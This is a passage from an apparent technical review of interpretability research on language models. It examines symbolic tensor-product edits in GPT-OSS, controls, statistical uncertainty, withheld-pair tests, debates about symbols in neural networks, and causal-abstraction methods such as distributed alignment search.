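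In sentences with relative clauses, however, mismatched edits succeeded about a quarter of the time on average, and between 38% and 61% of the time in the four cells in bold. In the worst cell, an edit calculated for a different grammatical change moved the adjective to the expected place more often than not. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to structure and not driven purely by word order. This is right, since every mismatched rate is well below the matched ones, but in sentences with relative clauses the edits also seem to change something about word order.

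One possible reason is that GPT-OSS uses a mixture of grammatical and linear positions. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility for neural networks in general when explaining the design of another experiment. If two grammatical roles often occur at the same place in a sentence, their vectors could be similar enough for an edit using one to have the same effect as an edit using the other. This does not explain why the passive task has both a high rate (0.53) and a low rate (0.07) for the same pair of sentences.

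### A later test with controls

The mismatched edits also show that changing the right tokens usually doesn't produce the intended answer if the change itself is wrong. Dawlah and colleagues made such controls central to their experiments, which did not use the symbolic formula.

Researchers gave three language models sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and asked which person had performed the action. At one layer, about three-quarters of the way through the model, they added a vector to the hidden state for one of the people, in the direction that made the model more likely to name that person. In Gemma-3-12B, adding the vector multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.6, and subtracting it reduced the odds by a similar factor. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The answers shifted in this way in two of the three models.

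A shift like this could occur because the model has become more inclined to say "doctor", without any change in its representation of who did what. To test this, Dawlah and colleagues compared sentences in which the doctor treats the nurse with sentences in which the nurse treats the doctor. The model normally favours "doctor" much more in the first kind. If the added vector changed the doctor's role, this gap should shrink. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the gap instead grew slightly, by 0.18 in log-odds. It grew by 0.22 with the vector for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef. The researchers could not distinguish the effect on the gap from the effect of the controls in any of the three models.

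The edits may have been too weak. As a check on their method, Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap the doctor for the nurse in the hidden state, which should have raised the probability of the other person by at least 5 percentage points. It rose by less than half a point in every model. The result doesn't contradict the success of complete edits in GPT-OSS, because they changed only one token at one layer, and local edits to roles also worked poorly in GPT-OSS. But it shows why an edit needs a control. When replacing "spy", for example, a researcher could add "astronaut" in the wrong role and check that the astronaut doesn't become the subject anyway.

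### How much chance affects the rates

With only 100 edits of each type in GPT-OSS, luck can move a rate by several percentage points. For a success rate p in n trials, a standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 95 successes in 100 trials, this gives (0.969 ± 0.047)/1.038, or about 0.89 to 0.98. McCoy and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on the small networks, and 950 successes in that many trials would give an interval of 0.93 to 0.96. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of 0.96.

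Some of the published rates, such as 0.978 and 0.892, can't come from a single set of 100 trials, which would give a whole percentage. They are probably averages over several fits of the formula, since each task had five. Five fits tested on the same 100 sentences give less information than 500 separate sentences would, so the uncertainty lies between that of 100 and 500 independent trials. For a rate of 0.95, 500 independent trials would narrow the interval to 0.93–0.97.

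On the cautious assumption of 100 trials, the gap between moving an adjective (0.980) and moving a prepositional phrase (0.892) is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap between changing a letter in a list (0.99) and changing which function the code calls (0.95) is only 1.7 standard errors and could easily be luck. The high rates for mismatched edits can't be luck, because their intervals are far from zero (0.51 to 0.70 for the rate of 0.61, and 0.29 to 0.48 for the rate of 0.38).

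The overall average of 0.903 is much more certain than any single rate. If it comes from 31 types with 100 trials each, chance could shift it by about one percentage point in either direction. That margin applies only to the 31 types the researchers chose, and a different set could have a quite different average.

### Edits that remain untested

McCoy and colleagues point out that all their tasks are fully systematic, meaning that a simple program could perform them perfectly. This makes the edits easy to score, because each edited problem has a known answer. It also leaves out most of what people use language models for:

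- **Long free text.** GPT-OSS's answers in these tasks are a number, a short list or a sentence. In a long answer, the model would increasingly rely on hidden states for its own words, which nobody has edited. An edit might then fade, or an early error might spread.
- **Input without a template.** The researchers defined roles only for the kinds of input they generated.
- **Broad traits such as tone or honesty.** These are not words in positions, so the fitted formulas have no terms for them. A researcher could add a role called "tone" with fillers such as "formal" and "friendly", but changing one to the other would then mean adding the same vector every time, much as activation steering does.
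- **Side effects on other tasks.** A test would have to edit a sentence and then ask several unrelated questions about it. Researchers have built benchmarks of this kind for other ways of editing hidden states.
- **Several independent edits at once.** Moving a relative clause changes many terms, but they all serve one change. The best evidence on repeated edits is still the small recurrent network that Soulos and colleagues studied, where even long series of edits usually produced the right output. If each edit to GPT-OSS succeeded independently at the average rate of 0.903, five together would succeed only 60% of the time.

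As of early December 2026, no later work appears to have tested any of these with symbolic edits. Dawlah and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it also used template sentences and measured only the probabilities of one-word answers.

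## Does a successful edit show that the model uses these symbols?

GPT-OSS gave the predicted answer after about 90% of the edits, and McCoy and colleagues infer that it relies on fillers bound to roles. They are inferring both that the edits act on a representation the model normally uses and that this representation has the structure of the formula.

Edits are better evidence of use than classifiers. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A classifier identified the task from hidden states with 100% accuracy, but copying the hidden state at any single position into another prompt never transferred the task. The task transferred only when the copy covered nearly all the positions. So a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output by itself. An edit that changes the answer shows that the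 edited state does affect the output, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends also asking which other explanations fit the evidence.

### Edits that work by another route

An edit can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch reproduced an output through disconnected and dormant components.

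Suppose a network has to output its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0, so the network uses only the third. To change the output from 4 to 6, a researcher adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden state (4, 0, 4). This gives (5, 1, 4), and the output is 2 + 4 = 6. The edit produces the intended output without changing the entry that the network uses.

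One objection to learned alignments is that a method that searches for any change that gives the right output could find this edit. DISCOVER is less prone to this problem because it fits the formula to hidden states without using the output. The real hidden states for 4 and 6 are (4, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 6), so the formula would give the edit (2, 0, 2), which changes the output through the third entry.

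A related worry is that edited hidden states may be unlike any that the network normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this often happens across a wide range of methods, and questions what such edits reveal about a network's natural mechanisms. Constituent surgery has the same problem because it combines the new word's term with deviations left over from the old sentence. But an unnatural hidden state is more likely to spoil an answer than to produce exactly the predicted one. The mismatched edits in the previous section also produced unnatural states, and most of those edits failed.

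### Why edits can't detect memorised pairs

The more serious objection is that the formula may have memorised a separate vector for each pair of filler and role. Write v(spy, subject) for the vector that stands for "spy as subject". Replacing the spy with an astronaut then gives

h′ = h − v(spy, subject) + v(astronaut, subject)

This edit requires only that the hidden state be a sum with one term per pair, so it works just as well if the two vectors have nothing in common with the vectors for "spy as object" and "astronaut as object".

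Analogy tests also can't show whether the model represents digits and positions separately. Zhang and McCoy tested equations such as ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩ on the hidden states of small recurrent networks, and the nearest sequence was the right one 99.2% of the time. They derive the equation from the TPR, where subtracting ⟨3 1 0⟩ and adding ⟨3 5 0⟩ cancels everything except the change from 1 to 5 in second position. But the same terms cancel if "1 in second position" and "5 in second position" are two unrelated vectors.

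McCoy and colleagues explain how a fitted formula can turn into a lookup table. Suppose each filler vector has a single 1, in a position no other filler uses, and 0 elsewhere, and the role vectors follow the same pattern. The matrix f ⊗ r then contains a single 1, in a cell that no other pair uses. W has one column for each cell, so the vector for a pair is the column for its cell, and training can set that column to anything. The formula would still have the form of a TPR, but its fillers and roles would only label rows and columns.

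### Testing pairs that the formula was not fitted to

McCoy and colleagues test whether the binding is systematic by fitting the formula without some pairs and then testing the formula on those pairs. The network itself trains on all the pairs, because the test is about how its vectors are organised, not how well it generalises to new input.

The first section's example shows when a formula can predict a withheld pair. The letters had the vectors f_A = (1, 0), f_B = (0, 1) and f_C = (3, 2), so f_C = 3f_A + 2f_B. In any role, C's term must then be three times A's term plus twice B's, so data on A and B in second position are enough to determine "C in second". If C had its own dimension instead, with f_C = (0, 0, 1), data on A and B would give no information about "C in second". A formula can therefore extend to new pairs only if its fillers share dimensions, and its predictions will be right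 only if the network's vectors have the same regularity.

For the letter networks, the researchers withheld A from first position, B from second, and so on up to F from sixth. They tested the formula on six-letter lists containing up to four of these letter-position pairs.

They compared the results with the best score possible without systematic binding. Take the list A M C D Q W, where A in first, C in third and D in fourth are new to the formula. At best, the decoder places M, Q and W correctly and knows that A, C and D are left over. It then has to guess how to put three letters into three empty places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do that and only one is right, so it succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!:

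| Withheld pairs | Best score without systematic binding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

A list with one withheld pair tests nothing, since the last letter can go in only one place. For longer lists, the baseline is generous because it assumes the formula conveys which letters are left over, even though the formula has no basis for their vectors. Guessing each of n missing letters from the whole alphabet would succeed only once in 26ⁿ tries.

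With several withheld pairs, the formula scored well above the baseline for every combination of architecture and task except ordinary Transformers that interleaved lists. Some combinations stayed near 100%, while others varied a lot between runs. The exception is odd because the same Transformers scored 1.00 on the lists that the researchers had set aside for tuning, which had B and E in their withheld positions. The result can evidently depend on which pairs the researchers withhold.

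The test needs more care with language models. If GPT-OSS represents positions partly by grammar and partly by word order, withholding "doctor" as subject may not be enough. The word could still appear in a phrase after the subject, at a place in the sentence that other subjects sometimes occupy, which would give the formula some information about the withheld case. McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates in which each grammatical position always falls at the same place in the sentence.

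The formula passed this test for full stops in all seven models, except in the first layer of some. For GPT-OSS, it also passed on every task except arithmetic.

### Arithmetic, where edits work but the test fails

In arithmetic, the researchers withheld the digits 1, 2 and 3 from the first number, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third. When a problem contained two withheld digits, the best formula led to the right answer 43% of the time, below the 50% baseline.

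Even a 50% baseline is too low, because swapping the two numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the answer. Every problem has three numbers, two of which are multiplied together. If each pair of positions is equally likely to hold the withheld digits, their order doesn't matter in a third of the problems, and the baseline rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67.

Yet replacing a digit in GPT-OSS succeeded 97.8% of the time. Arithmetic is therefore a real case of what the objection describes, because the edits nearly always work but there is no evidence that the model binds digits to positions systematically.

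It isn't evidence of the opposite either. The task has only 13 digits and signs, and the filler vectors have 100 entries, so each digit can easily have its own entry. Training data for the first number include only seven of the ten digits, which is little to generalise from. The formula might have missed an existing regularity. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the programming task also has a fairly small vocabulary and the formula did well on it.

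### How much depends on the penalty

The withheld-pair results come from a modified version of DISCOVER. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs:

loss = mean squared error + λ‖F‖₂,₁ + λ‖R‖₂,₁

F is a table with one column per filler vector, and R is the same for role vectors. The L2,1 norm adds up the lengths of a table's rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

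For example, let f_A = (1, 0) and f_B = (0, 1). The rows of F are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their lengths add up to 2. If f_B is (−1, 0) instead, the rows are (1, −1) and (0, 0), and their lengths add up to √2 ≈ 1.41. The squares of the entries sum to 2 in both cases, so an ordinary penalty on squares would be the same for both. The L2,1 penalty is lower for the second version, which leaves an entry unused. The L2,1 penalty therefore pushes fillers into shared dimensions, which a formula needs to predict new pairs.

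The researchers chose λ on one set of withheld pairs and ran the final tests on another. The scores on the first set show how much the penalty matters:

| Hidden states | Withheld pairs | Baseline | No penalty | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck Transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Full stop, Gemma-3-27b | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
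| Full stop, OLMo-2-13B | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Full stop, Llama-3.1-8b | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, code execution | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, three grammar tasks | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The paper labels the full-stop inputs as sentences, but five withheld pairs fit only its five-noun lists.)

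The grammar tasks provide the strongest evidence for systematic binding in a language model, because the formula generalised perfectly without the penalty. For full stops, the result depended on the penalty, and the formula failed completely on new pairs without it.

The result depends on the language model's representations as well as on the penalty. The penalty can make the formula systematic, but it does not affect the model's hidden states or the decoder that reads them. If the model had stored unrelated vectors for each pair, a systematic formula would have predicted the wrong vectors. The increase from 0.00 to 0.86 means that many different formulas fit the familiar pairs equally well, and that ordinary training tends to find one that has memorised them.

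However, this weakens the evidence from edits. McCoy and colleagues used the penalty only in the withheld-pair experiments, so the formulas behind the full-stop edits may well have been lookup tables. Those edits show that the hidden state has a separate part for each pair, and the withheld-pair tests show that these parts follow a common pattern, but the two findings come from different fits. A researcher could test both at once by fitting the penalised formula without the pair of "astronaut" and subject position, then using it to write "astronaut" into that position.

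### Do the networks of known structure settle the matter?

The control with two artificial encoders, described earlier, is relevant to the penalty because McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula with the same method and penalty they used for the letter networks. They left both encoders untrained because training can make separately stored vectors systematic, as it does with word vectors. The formula generalised for the encoder that computes a TPR but not for the one that gives each pair its own random vector.

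The penalty therefore does not create generalisation where the vectors have no regularity, which answers the simplest form of the worry. But the two encoders are extreme cases. A trained network might use f ⊗ r for most of a pair's vector and add something specific to the pair, such as an association between doctors and the subject position. McCoy and colleagues allow for this, and conclude only that networks encode systematic pairings "perhaps instead of, or perhaps in addition to" separate concepts. Testing encoders that mix the two codes in different proportions would show how much pair-specific content is compatible with a score such as 0.86.

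The control also used short lists of letters. On these lists, the formula scored at least 0.90 without the penalty in nine of the twelve combinations of architecture and task. Repeating the experiment with 300 nouns and vectors as long as Gemma's would be closer to the case where the penalty matters most.

### Does the formula fit because it has more parameters?

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, discuss a common objection to drawing lessons from language models, that they resemble Ptolemy's epicycles. Enough circles upon circles can reproduce any planetary path, so a good fit doesn't show why planets move as they do. The same objection applies to symbolic approximations if a formula with enough roles could fit anything.

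For the letter networks, the formula with bidirectional roles fitted better than the one with Wickelroles for every architecture and task, even though it had fewer adjustable numbers (about 26,600, compared with 40,800). The totals differ because each role vector has 20 entries, so the 21 bidirectional roles account for 420 numbers and the 729 Wickelroles for 14,580.

Part of the reason could be that Wickelroles can't distinguish every list. AABAAA and AAABAA, for instance, have the same pairs. But few random lists repeat letters this much, and Wickelroles were fairly accurate for bottleneck Transformers that reversed lists, so this defect can't fully explain their low scores elsewhere. The earlier comparison between left-to-right and right-to-left roles avoids the problem, because both schemes identify every list and have the same number of roles.

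These comparisons show that the number of parameters doesn't determine the fit. They don't rule out memorised pairs, which are possible with 21 roles as well as with 729. On GPT-OSS's grammar tasks, the two best schemes performed almost equally well, so the evidence for grammatical roles comes mainly from the mismatched edits. Those edits covered passivization and tense change but not question formation.

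### What the results leave undetermined

Even where the binding is systematic, the formula doesn't identify which of the related vector codes a network uses, and a good fit at every layer doesn't show that all layers hold the same information.

The formula also doesn't explain how the network produces its vectors. Most networks have no operation that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute one. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. How later layers process the structure and how it develops during training are also open questions.

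### Three readings of the evidence

Cognitive scientists have argued for decades over what neural networks imply about symbols. Eliminativists hold that successful networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, except as rough descriptions. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, a position between the two, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. They trace it to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which describes a network as satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. Hard rules can describe the resulting competence, but the network's actual performance will typically deviate from them.

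The fits and edits are difficult to reconcile with strict eliminativism, because the formula's symbols predict what GPT-OSS will do after a change it wasn't trained to handle. Against implementationalism, McCoy and colleagues point out that edits succeed only 90% of the time, and that decoders work better with the formula's vectors than with real hidden states (0.96 against 0.71 in one case). The failed edits are weak evidence because they have other possible causes, as discussed earlier. The decoder results are stronger evidence, but they show only that the full stop's hidden state departs from the formula, not that GPT-OSS uses that state when a task requires exact symbols.

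There is also little evidence so far about a limit. McCoy and colleagues suggest more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision or less noise as candidates, but don't commit to one. Each candidate implies a prediction. If the limit is more training, for example, the formula should fit later versions of a model better than earlier ones. Researchers could test this with Pythia, one of the seven models, because it belongs to a family designed for studying models across training and scale.

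### The connectionist reply

Lampinen's essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) argues for the connectionist tradition, which models thought with neural networks. On this view, people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, rather than doing so from birth. They use equations and programs as external tools and gradually internalise approximations of them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who understands one sentence can understand another with the same structure and equally familiar words. Lampinen replies that they overstated this. When adults learn something new in an experiment, their answers may agree with the systematic generalisation only 70–90% of the time, and professional mathematicians publish flawed proofs.

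Lampinen also cites AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, a DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level without needing a translation. General-purpose language models have since resolved open problems, and one found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. Lampinen concludes that intuition and pattern recognition drive such work, and that its success does not vindicate symbolic accounts of cognition.

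This argument is about how a reasoner finds the next step, whereas the TPR results are about how a network stores its input. A network could store an equation as digits bound to positions and still use learned patterns to select the next step. Internalised approximations of symbol systems also seem very similar to limitivism. The remaining dispute is mostly about which part of the account explains intelligent behaviour, and edits to stored words can't settle that.

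### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish the problem a system solves (David Marr's computational level) from the processes and representations it uses to solve it (his algorithmic level). People in this debate often confuse the two. For example, grammar may describe the problem of speaking English correctly even if no speaker applies grammatical rules internally.

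People's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples used to count as evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. Neural networks now do much the same. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that such behaviour no longer shows that a mind uses symbols, and that showing this would require new kinds of evidence, including evidence from inside networks.

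McCoy, who co-wrote that paper, has since helped to supply some. The withheld-pair tests and edits concern a network's representations, so they support a symbolic description at the algorithmic level for the tasks where they succeed. That support doesn't extend to people, and it may not extend to networks that learn from other kinds of data. Griffiths and colleagues think that training on language and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems, is critical. They also note that researchers still need a theory of when one system counts as implementing another. Without one, researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a 90% success rate is high enough.

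### Language models as a synthesis

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models combine symbolic and distributed processing because language requires both. English has firm rules ("a student is", never "a student are"), but it also allows "a group of students are crossing the street", where the verb agrees with the meaning of the noun rather than its form. Word meanings are even less regular than grammar.

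Neural networks can handle this range partly because they contain functions such as the sigmoid, which changes smoothly for inputs near 0 but acts almost like a two-way switch for large ones. Boleda collects evidence that models use this switch-like behaviour for grammar. In one translation model, changing a single neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine *las partes interesadas* into the masculine *los partidos interesados*, with the article, noun and adjective in agreement.

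Boleda counts a process as near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in a single linguistic construction. GPT-OSS's bound pairs don't obviously qualify, because editing one changes every entry of a hidden state, usually at several tokens. They are symbolic in a different sense, because their parts combine according to a rule even though they share the same entries. The two kinds of evidence could complement each other, since a few components can read a code that is spread over many neurons.

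A reviewer of Boleda's paper objected that nobody had shown that such local mechanisms work as symbols in a larger sense, or that they support general rules and logical inference. The syllogism and programming edits partly address that objection, though with a different kind of symbol. They provide little evidence about the synthesis as a whole, because McCoy and colleagues chose tasks without the irregularities that Boleda uses to argue for distributed processing.

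### Why do networks still struggle with new combinations?

Networks often have trouble with a familiar word in a new position, which should be easy if they bind words to positions systematically. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks learned to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object.

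The withheld-pair tests don't contradict this, because they withhold pairs only from the formula, not from the network. GPT-OSS's training data presumably contains most of the test nouns many times as both subjects and objects. The model's vectors for those pairs can follow a common pattern even if the pattern would not extend to pairs absent from that data.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a table. After training, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have kept its initial value, and the equation would fail. Training produced the regularity only for words in the text, and it is still an open question whether something similar happens in more complex networks.

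Experiments on images fit this explanation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations of familiar properties. It also proved that if a network represents each combination as a sum of its properties, two examples of each property value are enough for perfect generalisation. The difficulty is therefore learning a structure that covers the new combinations, and more diverse training categories helped.

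*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures this structure directly. Its "homomorphism error" is low if the vector for an expression such as "jump twice" follows systematically from the vectors for its parts. In small Transformers trained on commands like those in SCAN, this error predicted how well a model handled new combinations. This links representation to generalisation more closely than the TPR tests do, because the models themselves had not trained on the test combinations.

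The problem is less severe in large language models, which can write a proof as a Shakespearean poem, but Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between them and people. Binding can also be built into the network. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) replaces standard attention with a version that explicitly binds and unbinds the properties of objects, and reports better generalisation than existing components, especially when the properties interact. A built-in operation applies to every pair from the start, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples how far its binding extends, as a standard network does.

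## Can a network be edited through the variables of a causal model?

The edits described so far replace part of the input, such as a digit or a noun. A network that solves a problem in steps may also hold intermediate results, and the symbolic formula has no terms for those. In research on causal abstraction, a researcher writes a small algorithm that does the task in steps, then checks whether changing a value inside the algorithm has the same effect as changing some part of a hidden state.

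### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. One way to do this is to add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. For example, a model might add three numbers by calculating an intermediate variable S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input but gives S the value it has for a source input. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), S becomes 9 instead of 3, and the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

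The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network. Suppose the network's hidden state is (x + y, z) and its output is the sum of the two entries. The hidden state is (3, 3) for the base input and (9, 6) for the source input. Copying the first entry from the source state into the base state gives (9, 3), and the network outputs 12, as the causal model predicts.

A different network might compute (x, y + z) instead. It also adds correctly, so its ordinary outputs look the same. Copying its second entry from the source gives (1, 11), and the output is again 12, but only by accident. With (7, 5, 6) as the source, the causal model gives 15 and this network still gives 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

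IIA = (pairs for which network and causal model agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

With random digits from 0 to 9, the IIA is 1 for the first network and about 0.07 for the second. If the outputs agree for every possible swap of every variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues applied this to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT answered 88% of the test problems correctly and a recurrent network 46%. Swapping whole hidden states showed that BERT partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm for the task, but gave no evidence that the recurrent network did.

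### Learning which part of the hidden state to swap

In the example, S has an entry of its own. If a network spreads S over many entries, copying any one of them will fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its hidden state is

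h = (0.94p − 0.34q, 0.34p + 0.94q)

which is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if the two entries add up to more than 1.8.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the source's value of p into the base should turn it into (1, 1) and change the answer to "true". The two hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first entry gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first entry now gives (1, 1), which the forward rotation turns into (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true".

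Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data:

1. Choose a layer, a token, a variable of the causal model, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both hidden states by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy the first k entries from the rotated source to the rotated base.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its run.
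5. Compare the output with the causal model's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

Only R changes during training. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. The edited hidden state is

h′ = h_base + R⁻¹PR(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps the first k entries and sets the others to zero. Like constituent surgery, this adds a vector to the hidden state and leaves the rest alone, but the vector comes from a second run of the network.

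Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm, while the best match between its variables and groups of individual neurons reached 0.73. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, the IIA was about 0.5, which is chance level.

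In their second test, they trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word implies the other. They then learned a second rotation inside the subspace DAS had found, which split the subspace almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into one part for each word. BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the terms of the earlier sections, the words were fillers for the roles "word in the first sentence" and "word in the second". A high IIA for an intermediate result can therefore come from stored inputs that determine it. The same check failed to split the matching variables in the small network, which is better evidence that the small network had computed something new.

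### Price tags in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply DAS to a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Each prompt contained a price and an instruction to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

Standard DAS has to run again for each value of k, so Wu and colleagues made the size of the subspace another quantity to learn. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

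| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, the answer is no when the limits are 2.00 and 7.00 and the price is 1.00. If the value of "above the lower limit" is swapped in from a prompt with a price of 5.00, the answer should become yes, because 1.00 is below the upper limit. Alpaca's answers changed in this way about as often as they could, given its accuracy on ordinary prompts. The algorithms in the first two rows are compatible because the second contains the first one's variable.

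The random rotations matter because high scores are easy to get on a yes-or-no task. Wu and colleagues also ran their method on an untrained network of the same design. Its IIA reached 0.69, hardly above the 0.66 from always giving the more common answer. They even found a subspace that made the untrained network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no".

The rotations that Wu and colleagues learned transferred to new prompts in Alpaca, but in the untrained network the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell to zero on all three tests. In Alpaca, a rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 (IIA of 0.95). Rotations also still worked when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False" (IIA of 0.83 in both cases).

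Each variable is a single yes or no, but its subspace took up 5–10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. Some of that space may hold the price and the limits themselves, as the subspace in BERT held the two words.

### Following a chain of variables

In a computer program, binding means attaching a value to a variable's name. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small Transformer from scratch on 17-line programs with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q. The network has to give the value of the variable named in the last line. If that variable is z, it has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8, in a program that also contains lines outside this chain. Chains had up to four steps.

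Training went through three phases. The network first learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network tended to output the number in the first or second line, which was correct for many programs. Finally, accuracy rose above 99.9%, regardless of the length of the chain.

To trace how the finished network did this, the researchers ran each program again with a different starting number and copied hidden states from that run into the original run, one at a time. If the 8 becomes a 3, a successful copy makes the network answer 3. Copies generally worked at the right-hand side of each line in the chain, in a later layer for each successive line, as though the number were passing from line to line. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carried the number. But when the answer was on the first line, the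 number usually went straight to the end of the program in an early layer, because the network had kept its old shortcut and built the general method on top of it.

The trace is incomplete for the longest chains, the four-step programs. The network answered these correctly too, but copying a single hidden state had no effect beyond the second step. The copies also replace a whole hidden state, so they show where the value is but not how the hidden state combines it with a variable's name, which is what a TPR describes.

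### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

An edit should also preserve what it isn't meant to change, but the symbolic edits in GPT-OSS have not been tested for this on unrelated questions. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this for learned subspaces. In the part about cities, a researcher might copy Tokyo's continent into the hidden state for Paris. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there.

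Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included this part of RAVEL in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Half of the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another one. An edit that does nothing gets about half of them right, and so does one that turns Paris into Tokyo altogether. (Cities that share an attribute raise these baselines a little.)

Two other tasks involve intermediate results. In multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer. If the right answer comes first in the source question, the model should give the letter of the first option in the base question, whatever that letter is. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether a one is carried. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

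The table gives the IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Selected entries" means choosing individual entries of the hidden state. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Selected entries | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole hidden state |
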